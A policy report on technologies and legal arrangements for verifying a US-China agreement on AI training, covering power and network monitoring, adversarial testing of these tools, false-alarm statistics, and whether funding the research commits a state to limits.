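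A government could accept that drawback, since catching smugglers has its own value. It could also develop separate devices for an agreement, let Chinese engineers examine them, and promise not to use them for export enforcement. That promise would be hard to believe while the export controls remained in place. The most realistic course may be to base any shared work on equipment outside the chip.

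### What to put on the agenda

Shortly before the September summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to continue their talks on AI safety and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. They did so despite what *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes as fierce competition and accusations of theft. IFP recommends that the two countries use the talks to develop compatible guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. It also recommends that they discuss which verification technologies they might use, and whether they would check each other directly or bring in a third party.

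As a precedent for the guidelines, IFP cites a set of safety commitments that American and Chinese companies both signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The discussion of technologies is meant to inform research that each country does at home, so neither side would have to share a design. It could save a lot of money. If Chinese officials said early on that they would never allow an American processor in a data centre but might accept a power meter, American engineers could stop working on the processor.

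Some supporters of the talks may find even this too ambitious. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become an arms-control negotiation. They would leave out export controls and focus on shared problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that binding agreements are possible now, so it recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress on its own track.

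Their caution has some basis, because officials who hear the word "verification" may assume a treaty is coming and bring in the people most opposed to one. Asia Society lists access, verification and security among the worries that could damage the talks. But asking which tools each side might tolerate doesn't commit anyone to using them, and waiting for a negotiation would waste the years when engineers could still change their designs.

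A sensible compromise is to leave verification off the leaders' agenda and give it to a small group of scientists who report to both governments. MacCarthy and Schonander already want delegations to combine senior officials with technical experts, partly because of how a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. The group could start with a power meter and a few older servers that both countries already own, running public models. This would reveal almost nothing secret, and the two sides would learn fairly quickly whether they could agree on how to build one device and who may open it.

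## Testing the tools and judging whether they are ready

Two rivals could build a power meter together and still not know whether it would detect cheating. A government that funds such a tool should decide what counts as success before testing begins, because almost any tool looks good in a test that its own builders designed.

| Measure | What a funder should ask for |
|---|---|
| Chance of detection | The share of violations the tool catches, by size and by how hard the cheat tried to hide them |
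| Time to detection | Days from the start of a violation until the verifier is sure enough to act |
| False alarms | Alarms per site per month of honest work |
| Information leaked | What a skilled analyst could learn beyond whether the prover complied |
| Slowdown | The share of the site's computing time and money that checking uses up |
| Resistance to a state | How much money, time and skill attackers need to defeat the tool |

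Improving one of these figures often makes another worse. A more sensitive monitor catches more cheating but also raises more false alarms, and a monitor that collects more detailed data leaks more information. A funder can therefore learn very little from a single number, such as "97% accurate".

The time measure has to include the investigation. Daley points out that a system that detects a run only after the state has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Suppose one of the two rivals secretly starts the 100-day training run from the running example. The other side audits a sample of records every 30 days and needs another 30 days to investigate anything suspicious. If the first audit flags the run, the other side can confirm it by day 60. If only the second audit does, confirmation comes by day 90, when the model is nearly finished.

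Slowdown is the easiest to measure. Amodo has tested the memory wiping described earlier. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on the company's blog, estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or about a day if the disks were included. A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of the tray's working time without the disks and 14% with them, so whether operators would tolerate it depends on whether the disks must be wiped too. The post also corrects an earlier version that had left out part of a security requirement, and funders should welcome that sort of correction. Network taps look cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the upfront cost of tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world at under 0.01% of the cost of the site, which is less than $100,000 for a $1 billion data centre.

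### Tests of power monitoring

Some of the most detailed results so far come from power monitoring. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply cable of a single H200 chip at Amodo and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitoring program learned only from recordings of permitted work (answering requests and sitting idle) and raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings. Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The program caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

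That is an excellent result for one chip, but one false alarm every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips. A single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and it came while the chip was idle, so a busy site might have fewer false alarms. The model was also very small by current standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the monitor.

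Kimpson also distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so everybody notices. But if the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor may miss hidden training. A year without alarms could then mean either that the state complied or that the monitor could not detect violations. The verifier can guard against this by occasionally running known training and checking that the alarm goes off, although Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of corruption.

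A single meter for a whole building would be far easier to install than a probe on every chip. Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

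The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. A verifier loses almost nothing by waiting a day for a better answer when the run lasts for months. In small-scale training, the disguise also roughly doubled the compute needed at best and almost quadrupled it at worst. But all the power data came from a computer model, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. A government could fill this gap fairly cheaply by paying for measurements at a real data centre.

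In earlier studies, disguising a workload sometimes made it much harder to detect. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used 930 five-second recordings to tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. According to Kimpson, one of the four disguises in that project cut detection to between 48% and 88%, until a second test brought it back to at least 98%. Gargiulo warns that the four disguises were not a comprehensive test. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from the chips' own sensors. Kimpson and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 43–87% against the hardest disguised workloads.

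### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Amodo has described the design of its Sheffield pilot of taps and recomputation, which uses a rack of H200 chips, but has not reported results for the complete system. The recomputation method, DiFR, does have published results.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows for the small differences that appear when chips repeat the same work. The paper mentions an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one question produced 80 different answers, even though the model was always supposed to choose the most likely next word. In DiFR, the prover and the verifier use the same random numbers when the model picks each token. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, and the verifier measures how far apart the others are. When the prover secretly ran a heavily compressed version of the model, the verifier needed only 300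 tokens to distinguish it from the original almost perfectly.

Small changes were harder to spot when the two sides used different chips. With one model, normal differences between A100 and H200 chips were large enough to partly mask a slight change in settings. A verifier might therefore need the other country's chips to get a clear answer, which could be awkward between rivals. The tests also involved shortcuts and mistakes typical of a careless supplier, so they show little about a state that designs its cheating to evade the method.

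Lucid Computing plans a more hostile test. Amodo calls the attackers a "government-funded red team", but Lucid Computing says only that they belong to a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. According to the title of Lucid Computing's announcement, the project is in Europe, but the announcement does not name the institute or the country. It describes an 18-month plan and contains no results.

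The first version uses two servers with eight H100 chips each, running real work. Lucid will try to prove where the chips are, whether they are doing the declared work and which model they have loaded. Lucid does not see the institute's plan of attack in advance. The two will agree before testing on how to publish the results, including the failures. Lucid has also set itself some targets:

- estimate computing from power use to within 10% on H100 benchmarks
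- detect any unauthorised move of the chips
- detect network traffic above the agreed limits
- fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find

These rules are much better than letting a company evaluate its own work, but two of the targets are weaker than they look. Even if a tool's error is 10% on known benchmarks, a cheat could hide more than 10% of a site's computing. In the earlier calculation for A100 chips, an operator who chose how to run them could hide at least 41%. A promise to fix every serious flaw also does little if the testers are not good at finding flaws, and nobody can judge their skill while the institute is anonymous.

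Lucid calls the project's result "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. Lucid also reports that Amodo, in its own review of the field, rated the security of recomputation servers and the checks on tap installation as not on track, and found that red-teaming of recomputation had not started.

### Demonstrations and adversarial tests

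In a demonstration, everyone involved wants the tool to work. The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment was a demonstration, since both governments announced their nuclear explosions and neither tried to hide anything. A demonstration can show that engineers can install a device, how much it slows the site down and how often it raises false alarms during honest work. Measuring the chance of catching a cheat requires a different kind of test, in which someone benefits if the tool fails.

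Governments need both demonstrations and adversarial tests, and the demonstration should usually come first. Hiring expensive attackers to break a monitor is pointless if it already raises 27,000 false alarms a day. Once the tool works when nobody is trying to defeat it, the attackers should receive the complete design and their own copy of the equipment. Cankaya notes that a state could rehearse its attacks in secret on a replica and then use only those that worked reliably. A red team that first sees the device on the day of the test is therefore much weaker than the opponent it is supposed to represent.

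Adversarial tests in this field are still rare and small. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers of verification, on and off the chip, until researchers make substantial progress. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, found that many of the approaches were not yet ready for use at scale.

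### The grand challenge

IFP proposes a contest in which teams would try to cheat each other. It would work as follows:

1. The proposed consortium, AIVEC, asks AI companies and governments what kinds of agreement they might one day want.
2. Teams submit designs for verification systems. They could come from national AI institutes, such as CAISI and AISI, from AI companies or from elsewhere.
3. Judges and outside experts look for weaknesses in the designs and choose the best teams.
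4. Industry donates the hardware for several small clusters, perhaps with help from philanthropists. Each team gets full control of one cluster of, say, less than one megawatt, and a budget for building tools.
5. The teams run real AI work on their clusters and sign a series of mock agreements with each other. A team may install its devices on another's cluster only if the other team agrees.
6. Teams win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team broke one.

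One megawatt can power about 1,000 H100s. Two teams could sign a small version of the running example that requires them to declare every training run above 10²² operations. A cluster of that size would pass this threshold in about seven hours, so the organisers could fit dozens of rounds into a few months. They would need to decide in advance what counts as proof, and probably fine teams for false accusations. Otherwise a team could accuse everybody and collect the prize whenever it was right.

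The contest would be very good at exposing bad tools. If a small team defeats a device in three weeks, a state can too. The contest would also show how well the tools work together and how honest teams react to a false alarm, which no laboratory test does.

Surviving a contest is much weaker evidence that a device is secure than a successful attack is that it has a flaw. If 20 attempts to cheat all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate all 20 would fail about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%). That figure applies only to attackers like the contestants. A state can spend years on one attack, bribe a technician or tamper with chips in the factory. An intelligence agency that took part might hold back its best method.

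The contest also leaves out some of the hardest parts of the problem. The organisers would know where every cluster was, so nobody would have to look for undeclared sites. The teams would have few secrets that mattered to national security, so they might accept monitoring that an army would refuse. A team that cheated and lost would miss out on some money, whereas a state might face sanctions or the end of an agreement. A government should therefore use the contest to reject some tools and improve the rest, and leave the final tests to its own intelligence agencies.

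### What an alarm means

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 workloads and 1 in 1,000 breaks the rule. The test catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant workloads. It would then flag 95 violations and 999 compliant workloads.

| | Workloads that break the rule | Workloads that comply |
|---|---|---|
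| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| First check flags | 95 | 999 |
| Second check also flags | 90 | 10 |

After the first check, only 95 of the 1,094 alarms (about 9%) are real, so a state that treated each alarm as proof of cheating would usually be wrong.

A second, independent check with the same accuracy leaves about 100 alarms, of which 90% are real. This check can be slow and expensive and still be practical, because the verifier needs it for only about 1% of the workloads. However, it doubles the missed violations from five to about ten.

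The benefit depends on the two checks being independent. Two power meters on one cable would both mistake the same unusual but honest program for training. If the second check wrongly flags half of the honest workloads that the first one wrongly flagged, about 505 false alarms remain, and only 15% of the alarms are real. Power monitoring followed by recomputation is a better pair because the two methods use different evidence. The benefit also shrinks if cheating is rarer. If 1 workload in 100,000 breaks the rule, only 8% of the alarms are real even after two independent checks.

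False alarms can also be deliberate. A prover might cause many harmless ones until inspectors stopped taking them seriously. A verifier might cause them to see more, and Cankaya observes that a device can leak one bit of information with each deliberate failure. Agreeing on a normal fault rate would help here too, because a higher rate would then be suspicious in itself.

### How much doubt is acceptable

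Even if the tests go well and both governments accept the figures, they still have to decide whether the figures are good enough. Daley reports that Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that technical ability alone cannot settle this. Engineers can measure what an instrument misses and what it costs to evade it, which rules out some positions, but how much of the remaining risk to tolerate is a political judgement.

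For example, an American sceptic and a supporter could both correctly cite the same paper's simulated results for data centre power. The sceptic could say that one in eight disguised runs goes undetected through a full day of monitoring. The supporter could reply that such a run would last for 100 days and that disguising it would at least roughly double the compute it needed.

A simple condition for deterrence leads to the same conclusion. Following work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, Cankaya writes that a state will not cheat if

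chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose being caught would cost a state $100 billion. If a secret model is worth $20 billion to it, a detection chance just above 20% is enough to deter it. If the model is worth $90 billion, the chance must exceed 90%. If the state believes that a secret lead would make it permanently dominant, even certain detection may not deter it. Engineers can estimate only the chance of detection, because the cost depends on how the other state would respond and the gain depends on what leaders believe about AI.

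A government that badly wants an agreement could misuse Gallagher's argument by calling a poor tool adequate and dismissing its critics as political. Opponents of the agreement can instead reject an adequate tool. Daley expects some of them to present "killer amendments" as engineering requirements, treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Governments can partly guard against both by writing down their standard before they see the results. They would have to specify how large a hidden run the system must catch, with what probability and how soon, and how to count a run that a state splits between several sites. They could still change the standard later, but they would have to explain why.

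### Daley's two remedies

Daley's first remedy is filterability, which keeps evidence of compliance separate from the prover's secrets. Testers would work out what each device reveals beyond the agreed answer, including what a rival could learn by asking many questions or combining the answers with other sources. The rules would also give the prover records it could audit and limit how long the verifier could keep the data.

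A funder could test whether a monitor leaks information about the operator by comparing two groups of analysts. One would get six months of the monitor's output along with public information about the site, and the other only the public information. Both would then try to guess, for instance, when the operator would finish its next model. If the first group did clearly better, the monitor would be leaking. The funder should repeat the test as AI analysts improve.

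Collecting less data may be the simplest way to protect secrets. The AViD report suggests that the coarse data from power sensors could be an advantage between countries, since it reveals less commercially valuable information. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second from one chip. The simulated building meter needed only two a second, which would give a spy far less information. But nobody has yet shown that such a slow meter works at a real site.

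The second remedy is to "red-team doubt". When somebody claims that a state could evade the system, testers would examine the claim against a threat model, a description of the attacker's abilities, knowledge and resources that both sides had agreed on in advance. They would disclose who paid for the work, have an independent group repeat it and publish the range of uncertainty. Where the details would help a cheat, a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trusted, would release only its conclusions. In the test ban debate, this procedure would have shown much sooner what cavity decoupling would require.

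An agreed list of threats will still miss those that nobody has thought of, and each state has a reason to keep its best attack off the list. The list should therefore stay open to new entries, as long as whoever proposes one provides a working example or a serious estimate of its cost. Daley accepts that the procedure will not remove politics from verification and that it fails if the two sides do not trust the panel.

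### Signs to look for

A tool is probably ready for a trial between states when:

- an outside team with the full design and its own copy has failed to beat it cheaply
- the false-alarm rate comes from months of honest work at a real data centre
- the prover's own security service has tested what it leaks and would allow it into a sensitive building

A programme has probably stalled if:

- its builders are still the only people who have attacked the tool
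- accuracy keeps rising on ordinary workloads, but nobody reports results for disguised ones
- it has been two servers away from a real data centre for several years

Officials may be using the research to delay a decision if:

- they raise the required detection rate each time a tool reaches it, without pointing to a new threat
- they ask for another study of an evasion method but will not pay anyone to try it
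- they refuse to name any result that would satisfy them

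## Settling whether the funding commits a state to limits

Opponents of an AI agreement have some reason to worry about even a small testbed, because a state that pays for ways to check a limit may find it harder to refuse the limit. Some supporters hope for this, while others insist that the research commits nobody to anything.

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "commit". A state has committed itself legally if it would break the law by carrying on as before. It has committed itself politically if its leaders could lawfully back out but doing so would damage their standing with voters, allies or a rival. It has committed itself in practice if equipment, contracts and habits have made it difficult to carry on as before.

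### When a treaty starts to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the usual rules for treaties. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever they call it. States can consent to it by signing, by ratifying or in any other way they agree on. Arms control treaties usually require a signature and then ratification, sometimes years later.

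Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but is not yet bound by it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", until it makes clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to take effect, unless the wait becomes unduly long. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel opinion *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) treats Article 18 as a principle that countries generally accept.

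Suppose the two rivals have signed their agreement to declare large training runs but not yet ratified it. Neither has to declare anything. But if one used the time to move 29,000 chips to a secret site, it would probably breach Article 18, because its later declarations would mean very little.

Research funding comes much earlier than this. When Congress votes money for power meters, no other state is a party to anything. Even a joint project with China would create duties only about the project, such as supplying servers or sharing results. Officials should be more careful with trial periods. Article 25 lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, before it takes effect, so a "trial" of the reporting rules could create real duties unless the text excludes them. (Either state could end those duties by announcing that it will not join.)

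Long talks do not create a duty to reach an agreement either. Bolivia gave up most of its coastline to Chile in 1904, and the two countries have discussed a corridor to the sea intermittently since then, according to MercoPress' *Chile cannot be forced to negotiate a Bolivian sovereign access* (2018). Bolivia argued that Chile now had to negotiate, but the International Court of Justice ruled in *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018) that Chile had never taken on such an obligation. American and Chinese scientists could therefore discuss verification for years without obliging their governments to negotiate a treaty, as long as nobody promised treaty negotiations along the way.

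### When a public statement binds

A leader can also bind a state without a treaty. In the best-known example, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice (1974) to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but between June and October 1974 its president and ministers announced several times that that summer's tests would be the last above ground.

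In June the French embassy in New Zealand wrote that the tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events", which left room for more. In October the French defence minister twice ruled out atmospheric tests in 1975, and when someone remarked that he had left out that qualification, he agreed that he had.

The court decided that France had bound itself. The judges held that a public statement binds a state if the state intends it to. Nobody has to offer anything in return, accept the promise or reply to it, and the statement can be spoken or written. New Zealand's prime minister had complained that France was keeping its options open, but the judges preferred their own reading. They added that France could not change its mind at will.

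It is debatable whether France meant to take on a legal duty, since it had always denied that the law required it to stop. The finding was also convenient for the court, which could then close the case without deciding whether the tests were lawful. The court said that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted narrowly. In two cases in 1986, it examined other declarations and found no intention to be bound.

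The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, later turned the case law into ten principles. A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are "clear and specific". Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can make a binding declaration by virtue of their office, and other ministers may be able to do so within their own field. A state cannot withdraw such a declaration arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on what the declaration said about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

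The table applies these principles to some invented statements about AI.

| Statement | Does it bind the United States to a limit? |
|---|---|
| Congress gives an agency $37 million to build and attack verification tools | No. It contains no promise about AI development |
| The president says, "We are building these tools and hope one day to use them" | No. A hope is not a clear and specific duty |
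| The president says, "We will declare every run above 10²⁶ operations once China does" | Possibly, if China meets the condition and the president meant a legal promise |
| The president says, "From January we will train no model above 10²⁶ operations" | Quite possibly. It closely resembles what France said |

Funding the research does not in itself commit a state to limits, but what a leader says when launching the programme could. Domestic law might not undo a careless promise. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note accepting Venezuelan sovereignty over a group of islands. The note was void in Colombian law because he had no authority to make the commitment, yet Colombia has not contested it internationally.

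A rival would have trouble enforcing such a promise in court. Neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so the court could hear the case only if both agreed or some other treaty allowed it. Breaking the promise would mostly damage the state's reputation.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961

The U.S. Congress' *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) funded verification research and forbade the government to treat it as permission to disarm. The act set up an agency for this purpose, and Section 31 required the agency to sponsor research on subjects including how to detect weapons tests and inspect armaments. The agency could also train staff for control systems that future agreements "may" create.

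Section 33 then barred any action under this or any other law that would oblige the United States to disarm, or to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments, unless the action was taken under the president's treaty-making power or Congress passed a further law. Similarly, under section 34 the agency could plan an inspection system and prepare to fund it, but could put it into effect only "as authorized by law".

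The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments* explains that many members of Congress distrusted the new agency and wanted section 33 to stop a president from making arms control deals alone. Their distrust did not prevent the research. According to the United States Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (2010), Congress told the agency in 1989 to keep a database on verification methods that covered "potential" treaties as well as existing ones.

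Congress abolished the agency in 1999 and gave its work to the State Department, but the bar on limits remains in the current law, which Counsel Stack's *Policy formulation* reproduces. Since 1994, though, the bar has covered only limits that are "militarily significant".

#### The 1972 standstill

Section 33 had an important test in 1972. President Nixon had signed two agreements with the Soviet Union, one limiting defences against ballistic missiles (the ABM Treaty) and one limiting the missiles themselves. Before either had been through Congress, both governments agreed to do nothing that the agreements would prohibit. Nixon's lawyers asked the Justice Department whether this standstill broke section 33.

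The Office of Legal Counsel admitted that one could make "a technical argument" that the standstill violated the bar, since it looked like an obligation to limit arms without a treaty or a law. But the Office concluded that Nixon was complying with the bar, because Congress had wanted to stop presidents from acting on their own and he was asking for its approval. The Office added that the wording requires action "pursuant to the treaty making power", and that this power includes temporary arrangements during negotiations.

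The lawyers also thought the president could stop work on weapons that Congress had already paid for. The defence secretary had just suspended construction of a missile defence site in Montana. So the United States began to observe real limits before Congress had approved any, and the clause that should have prevented this had little effect. But Nixon had already signed the agreements, which is very different from funding research.

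#### Adapting the wording to AI

The Act is a good model for structuring an AI programme because it authorised research, barred limits and left installation for a later decision. It also made research results public unless there was a good reason to withhold them, which would suit devices that a rival has to examine.

Copying the words would not work, though. The bar protects "Armed Forces or armaments", and a company's chatbot is neither. A deal to limit commercial training runs might therefore escape the bar entirely, unless the same limit also restricted military AI. The authority for research has the same gap, because it covers arms control and an agreement on civilian AI may not count. A new clause could read:

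> Nothing in this programme gives the United States a duty to any other state to limit the training or use of AI systems, or the computing power available for them, unless a treaty or a further Act of Congress creates that duty.

This would still not stop a president from holding back voluntarily, and it would not affect domestic regulation. The administration set up its de facto licensing of frontier models in 2026 without a treaty or any verification tools, so anyone who mainly fears domestic control would need a different clause.

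A later administration might also challenge a stricter version of the clause. The Office of Legal Counsel (1996) objected to a bill that would have required any substantial change to the ABM Treaty to go through the treaty process, arguing that the bill intruded on the executive's power to interpret and carry out treaties. That dispute concerned a treaty already in force, so it gives weaker support to an objection against a clause about new limits.

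### Whether research creates political pressure

Verification research that makes an agreement possible also makes one more likely, although supporters sometimes promise that it will do only the first. If the tools would never change whether two states reach a deal, governments would have little reason to develop them for one. Someone who thinks any limit on AI would be a mistake is therefore right to count this effect against the research.

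But the effect could be small, and it could be in either direction. In the invented figures used earlier, governments have a 10% chance of coming to want an agreement. Suppose they could then reach one 50% of the time with crude methods and 55% with better tools.

| Effect of the research | Chance that governments want a deal | Chance that they can then reach one | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
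| No research | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Better tools only | 10% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Better tools and more interest in a deal | 12% | 55% | 6.6% |
| Better tools and less interest in a deal | 8% | 55% | 4.4% |

The tools alone add half a percentage point to the chance of an agreement. A modest rise in political interest adds twice that on top, while a modest fall, from 10% to about 9%, would cancel the gain. The research's effect on politics therefore matters a lot, and people have suggested several ways it might create pressure.

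If verification tools worked, leaders could no longer argue against a deal by saying that nobody could check it. That would put pressure only on leaders who really object for that reason, not on a president who wants to stay ahead in AI. Opponents could also switch to another objection, and they usually have several.

Funding could build a constituency for verification, because people who build the tools will want governments to use them, and Amodo already lobbies for public money. But the 30 posts in the illustrative first-year budget would make a very small interest group compared with the AI companies. A programme that equipped hundreds of data centres would create a stronger constituency, because its suppliers would lose a large market if governments abandoned verification.

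**Signalling to a rival.** In *Remarks in New York City Upon Signing Bill*, Kennedy (1961) said that the new Act "symbolizes the importance" the United States placed on arms control. The signal was weak because the Soviet Union had begun a large series of nuclear tests that same month and could see that the Act restrained nobody. A rival can also learn little about a state's intentions from its verification research, because a state that planned to cheat would want to study the tools too. Letting a rival's engineers put a meter in a working data centre would be a much better signal, since a state with something to hide would be reluctant to do it.

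Funding verification research can make it harder for a government to back out later, mostly because of publicity and foreign partners. A government can cancel a grant without anybody outside the field noticing. It would find it harder to cancel a joint experiment with China a week before it started, or to ignore a successful one after its own president had praised it. A government that wants to avoid this pressure can keep the early work domestic and fairly quiet, but a rival will then trust the results less.

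Others fear the opposite, that research will become a substitute for an agreement. A minister under pressure to act on AI can announce a testbed, promise to wait for the results and avoid the harder decision for two years. The history of nuclear testing supports this fear more than the fear of being rushed into limits, because governments funded decades of seismology while they continued testing.

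Both fears can come true at different times. In the first few years, before the tools work, research gives leaders a reason to wait. Once the tools work, that reason disappears and the pressure to use them grows. Opponents of limits therefore have more to fear from a programme's success than from its start, and supporters should ask early what decision will follow if the tests go well.

### From a paper study to the power to enforce

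Practical commitment depends on how far the work has gone.

| Step | Example | What the state or its companies give up | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper study | Deciding which claims a tool should check | Staff time | End the contract |
| Prototype | A power meter on the government's own test servers | Money | Switch it off |
| Installed device | A network tap in a commercial data centre | Some secrecy and computing time | Remove it, if it is outside the chip |
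| Reporting duty | Companies must declare training runs above a threshold | The right to keep those runs private | Change the law |
| Power to enforce | Officials can stop a run, or the chip refuses it | The freedom to do the run | Change the law and perhaps replace the chips |

Studies and prototypes hardly change AI development, because companies can still train whatever models they like. The first real constraints come when devices are installed, even if the operator volunteered. A device creates new records, which a court or a congressional committee may ask to see. The operator also starts to plan around the device, for instance by keeping its most secret work at another site.

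How easily a government can undo verification measures depends on the hardware. An engineer can take a clamp off a supply cable in minutes, but a monitoring feature inside a chip will stay there for as long as the chip is in use, even if the agreement it was meant for is never reached. Governments that want to be able to undo these measures should therefore develop external devices first, which rivals also find easiest to trust.

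The law first compels companies when it requires them to report, or earlier if it requires them to install the device. Moving from reporting to a tighter rule may need very little new equipment. The running example only requires states to declare runs above 10²⁶ operations. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit runs above 10²⁴, which 29,000 H100 chips would reach in about a day. If a system can count operations reliably, officials could turn the reporting rule into the prohibition by lowering the threshold and adding a penalty.

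Taking one step in the table does not automatically lead a state to the next, because somebody new can refuse at each step. A programme manager can approve a prototype, but a data centre's owner has to agree to host a voluntary device, and in the United States a general reporting duty would normally need Congress. States can also skip steps for reasons unrelated to any agreement. The Chip Security Act and the proposed registry of chip sales, for example, would both serve export controls, and either could restrict people well before verification research produces anything.

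### Who expects the research to lead to limits

IFP wants governments to prepare without committing, and it defines pacing as a conditional plan. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be seriously dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and chips from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. The plan would not slow anything down before then, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

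IFP says it is not asking the government or companies to commit to a particular set of guidelines for managing these risks. It does not say the same about verification, and some of its proposals go beyond research. For example, one would let CAISI pay AI companies to deploy verification technologies, which is the third step in the table above.

It also has an argument that should appeal to people who dislike limits. If AI caused a serious scare and governments had prepared nothing, they might adopt a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres. Targeted tools would give them a milder alternative. This argument is convincing but incomplete, because a frightened government with good tools could also impose limits that it would otherwise have dismissed as impossible to enforce.

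MIRI wants the tools for almost the opposite reason. Its researchers wrote the draft treaty because they think superintelligent AI, if built with anything like current methods, could well kill everyone. They want to halt progress towards it, potentially for decades, and to have the means "ready to implement once the political will to do so exists". They accept that the will does not exist yet, but they think delay is dangerous because new ways of developing AI or a wider spread of chips could make monitoring impossible.

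The draft acknowledges that it would give up America's lead in AI, risk leaking secrets through verification and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though it argues that the current path carries a greater risk of such abuse. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

IFP and MIRI would use similar meters and taps for very different policies, so supporting the research does not mean supporting a halt. Sceptics can respond that a tool built for IFP's milder policy would also serve MIRI's. Both points are correct, and engineers cannot build a meter that only governments with moderate policies could use.

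Other critics distrust the people asking for limits. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation on frontier AI companies "regulatory capture", a term for companies bending regulation to their own advantage. Sacks was not talking about verification research, and someone could share his view of the plan and still want to know how to check on China.

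The worry that verification could favour large companies does apply to some tools. If monitoring equipment cost $2 million per site regardless of size, it would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion data centre but 20% to that of a $10 million one. Large companies might then support strict verification because it would hurt their smaller competitors more. One of IFP's tests for new policies is that they should not create machinery that concentrates power in a few companies. Funders can reduce this danger by including a tool's cost at small sites among its design targets.

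Fear of domestic surveillance has more to do with how a government finds and monitors chips. Under MIRI's draft, domestic police forces as well as intelligence agencies would look for them, and a limit of 16 chips would affect university laboratories and small firms. Some devices are also more worrying than others, since a power meter reveals nothing about users or their requests, but the traffic recorded by a network tap includes customers' questions. Under the designs described earlier, that traffic would stay with the operator, but the operator would have to store it, so a government that wanted to know what its citizens were asking would know who had the records.

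Congress acted on the same kind of fear in 1963, when it added a sentence to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act saying that nothing in it allowed the government to interfere with people's guns. An Act about missiles and nuclear tests was never very likely to lead to gun control, but the sentence did no harm and is still in the Act.

### Clauses that keep a programme neutral

A government can write its intentions into the law or contract that sets up the programme. Each clause below helps with a particular risk but leaves others unaddressed.

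| Clause | What it does | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit disclaimer | States that the research creates no duty to limit AI | A leader's later promise, or voluntary restraint |
| Tools not tied to one rule | Avoids deciding in advance what an agreement should say | Use of the same tools for a much stricter rule |
| Review dates | Makes officials justify continuing | A review that approves everything, or one that opponents use to kill useful work |
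| Separate authority for deployment | Needs a new decision before anyone installs a device outside a test site | Pressure on the people who make that decision |
| Ban on spending | Denies money for carrying out an unapproved agreement | Limits that cost nothing to observe |
| Ban on domestic use | Keeps police and tax officials away from the records | Repeal in an emergency |

The separate authority is probably the most useful, because it applies at the step where constraints begin. It could follow section 34 of the 1961 Act and let an agency plan and test a system but not operate one. The law would have to define a test site strictly, or the agency might describe a hundred commercial data centres as a pilot.

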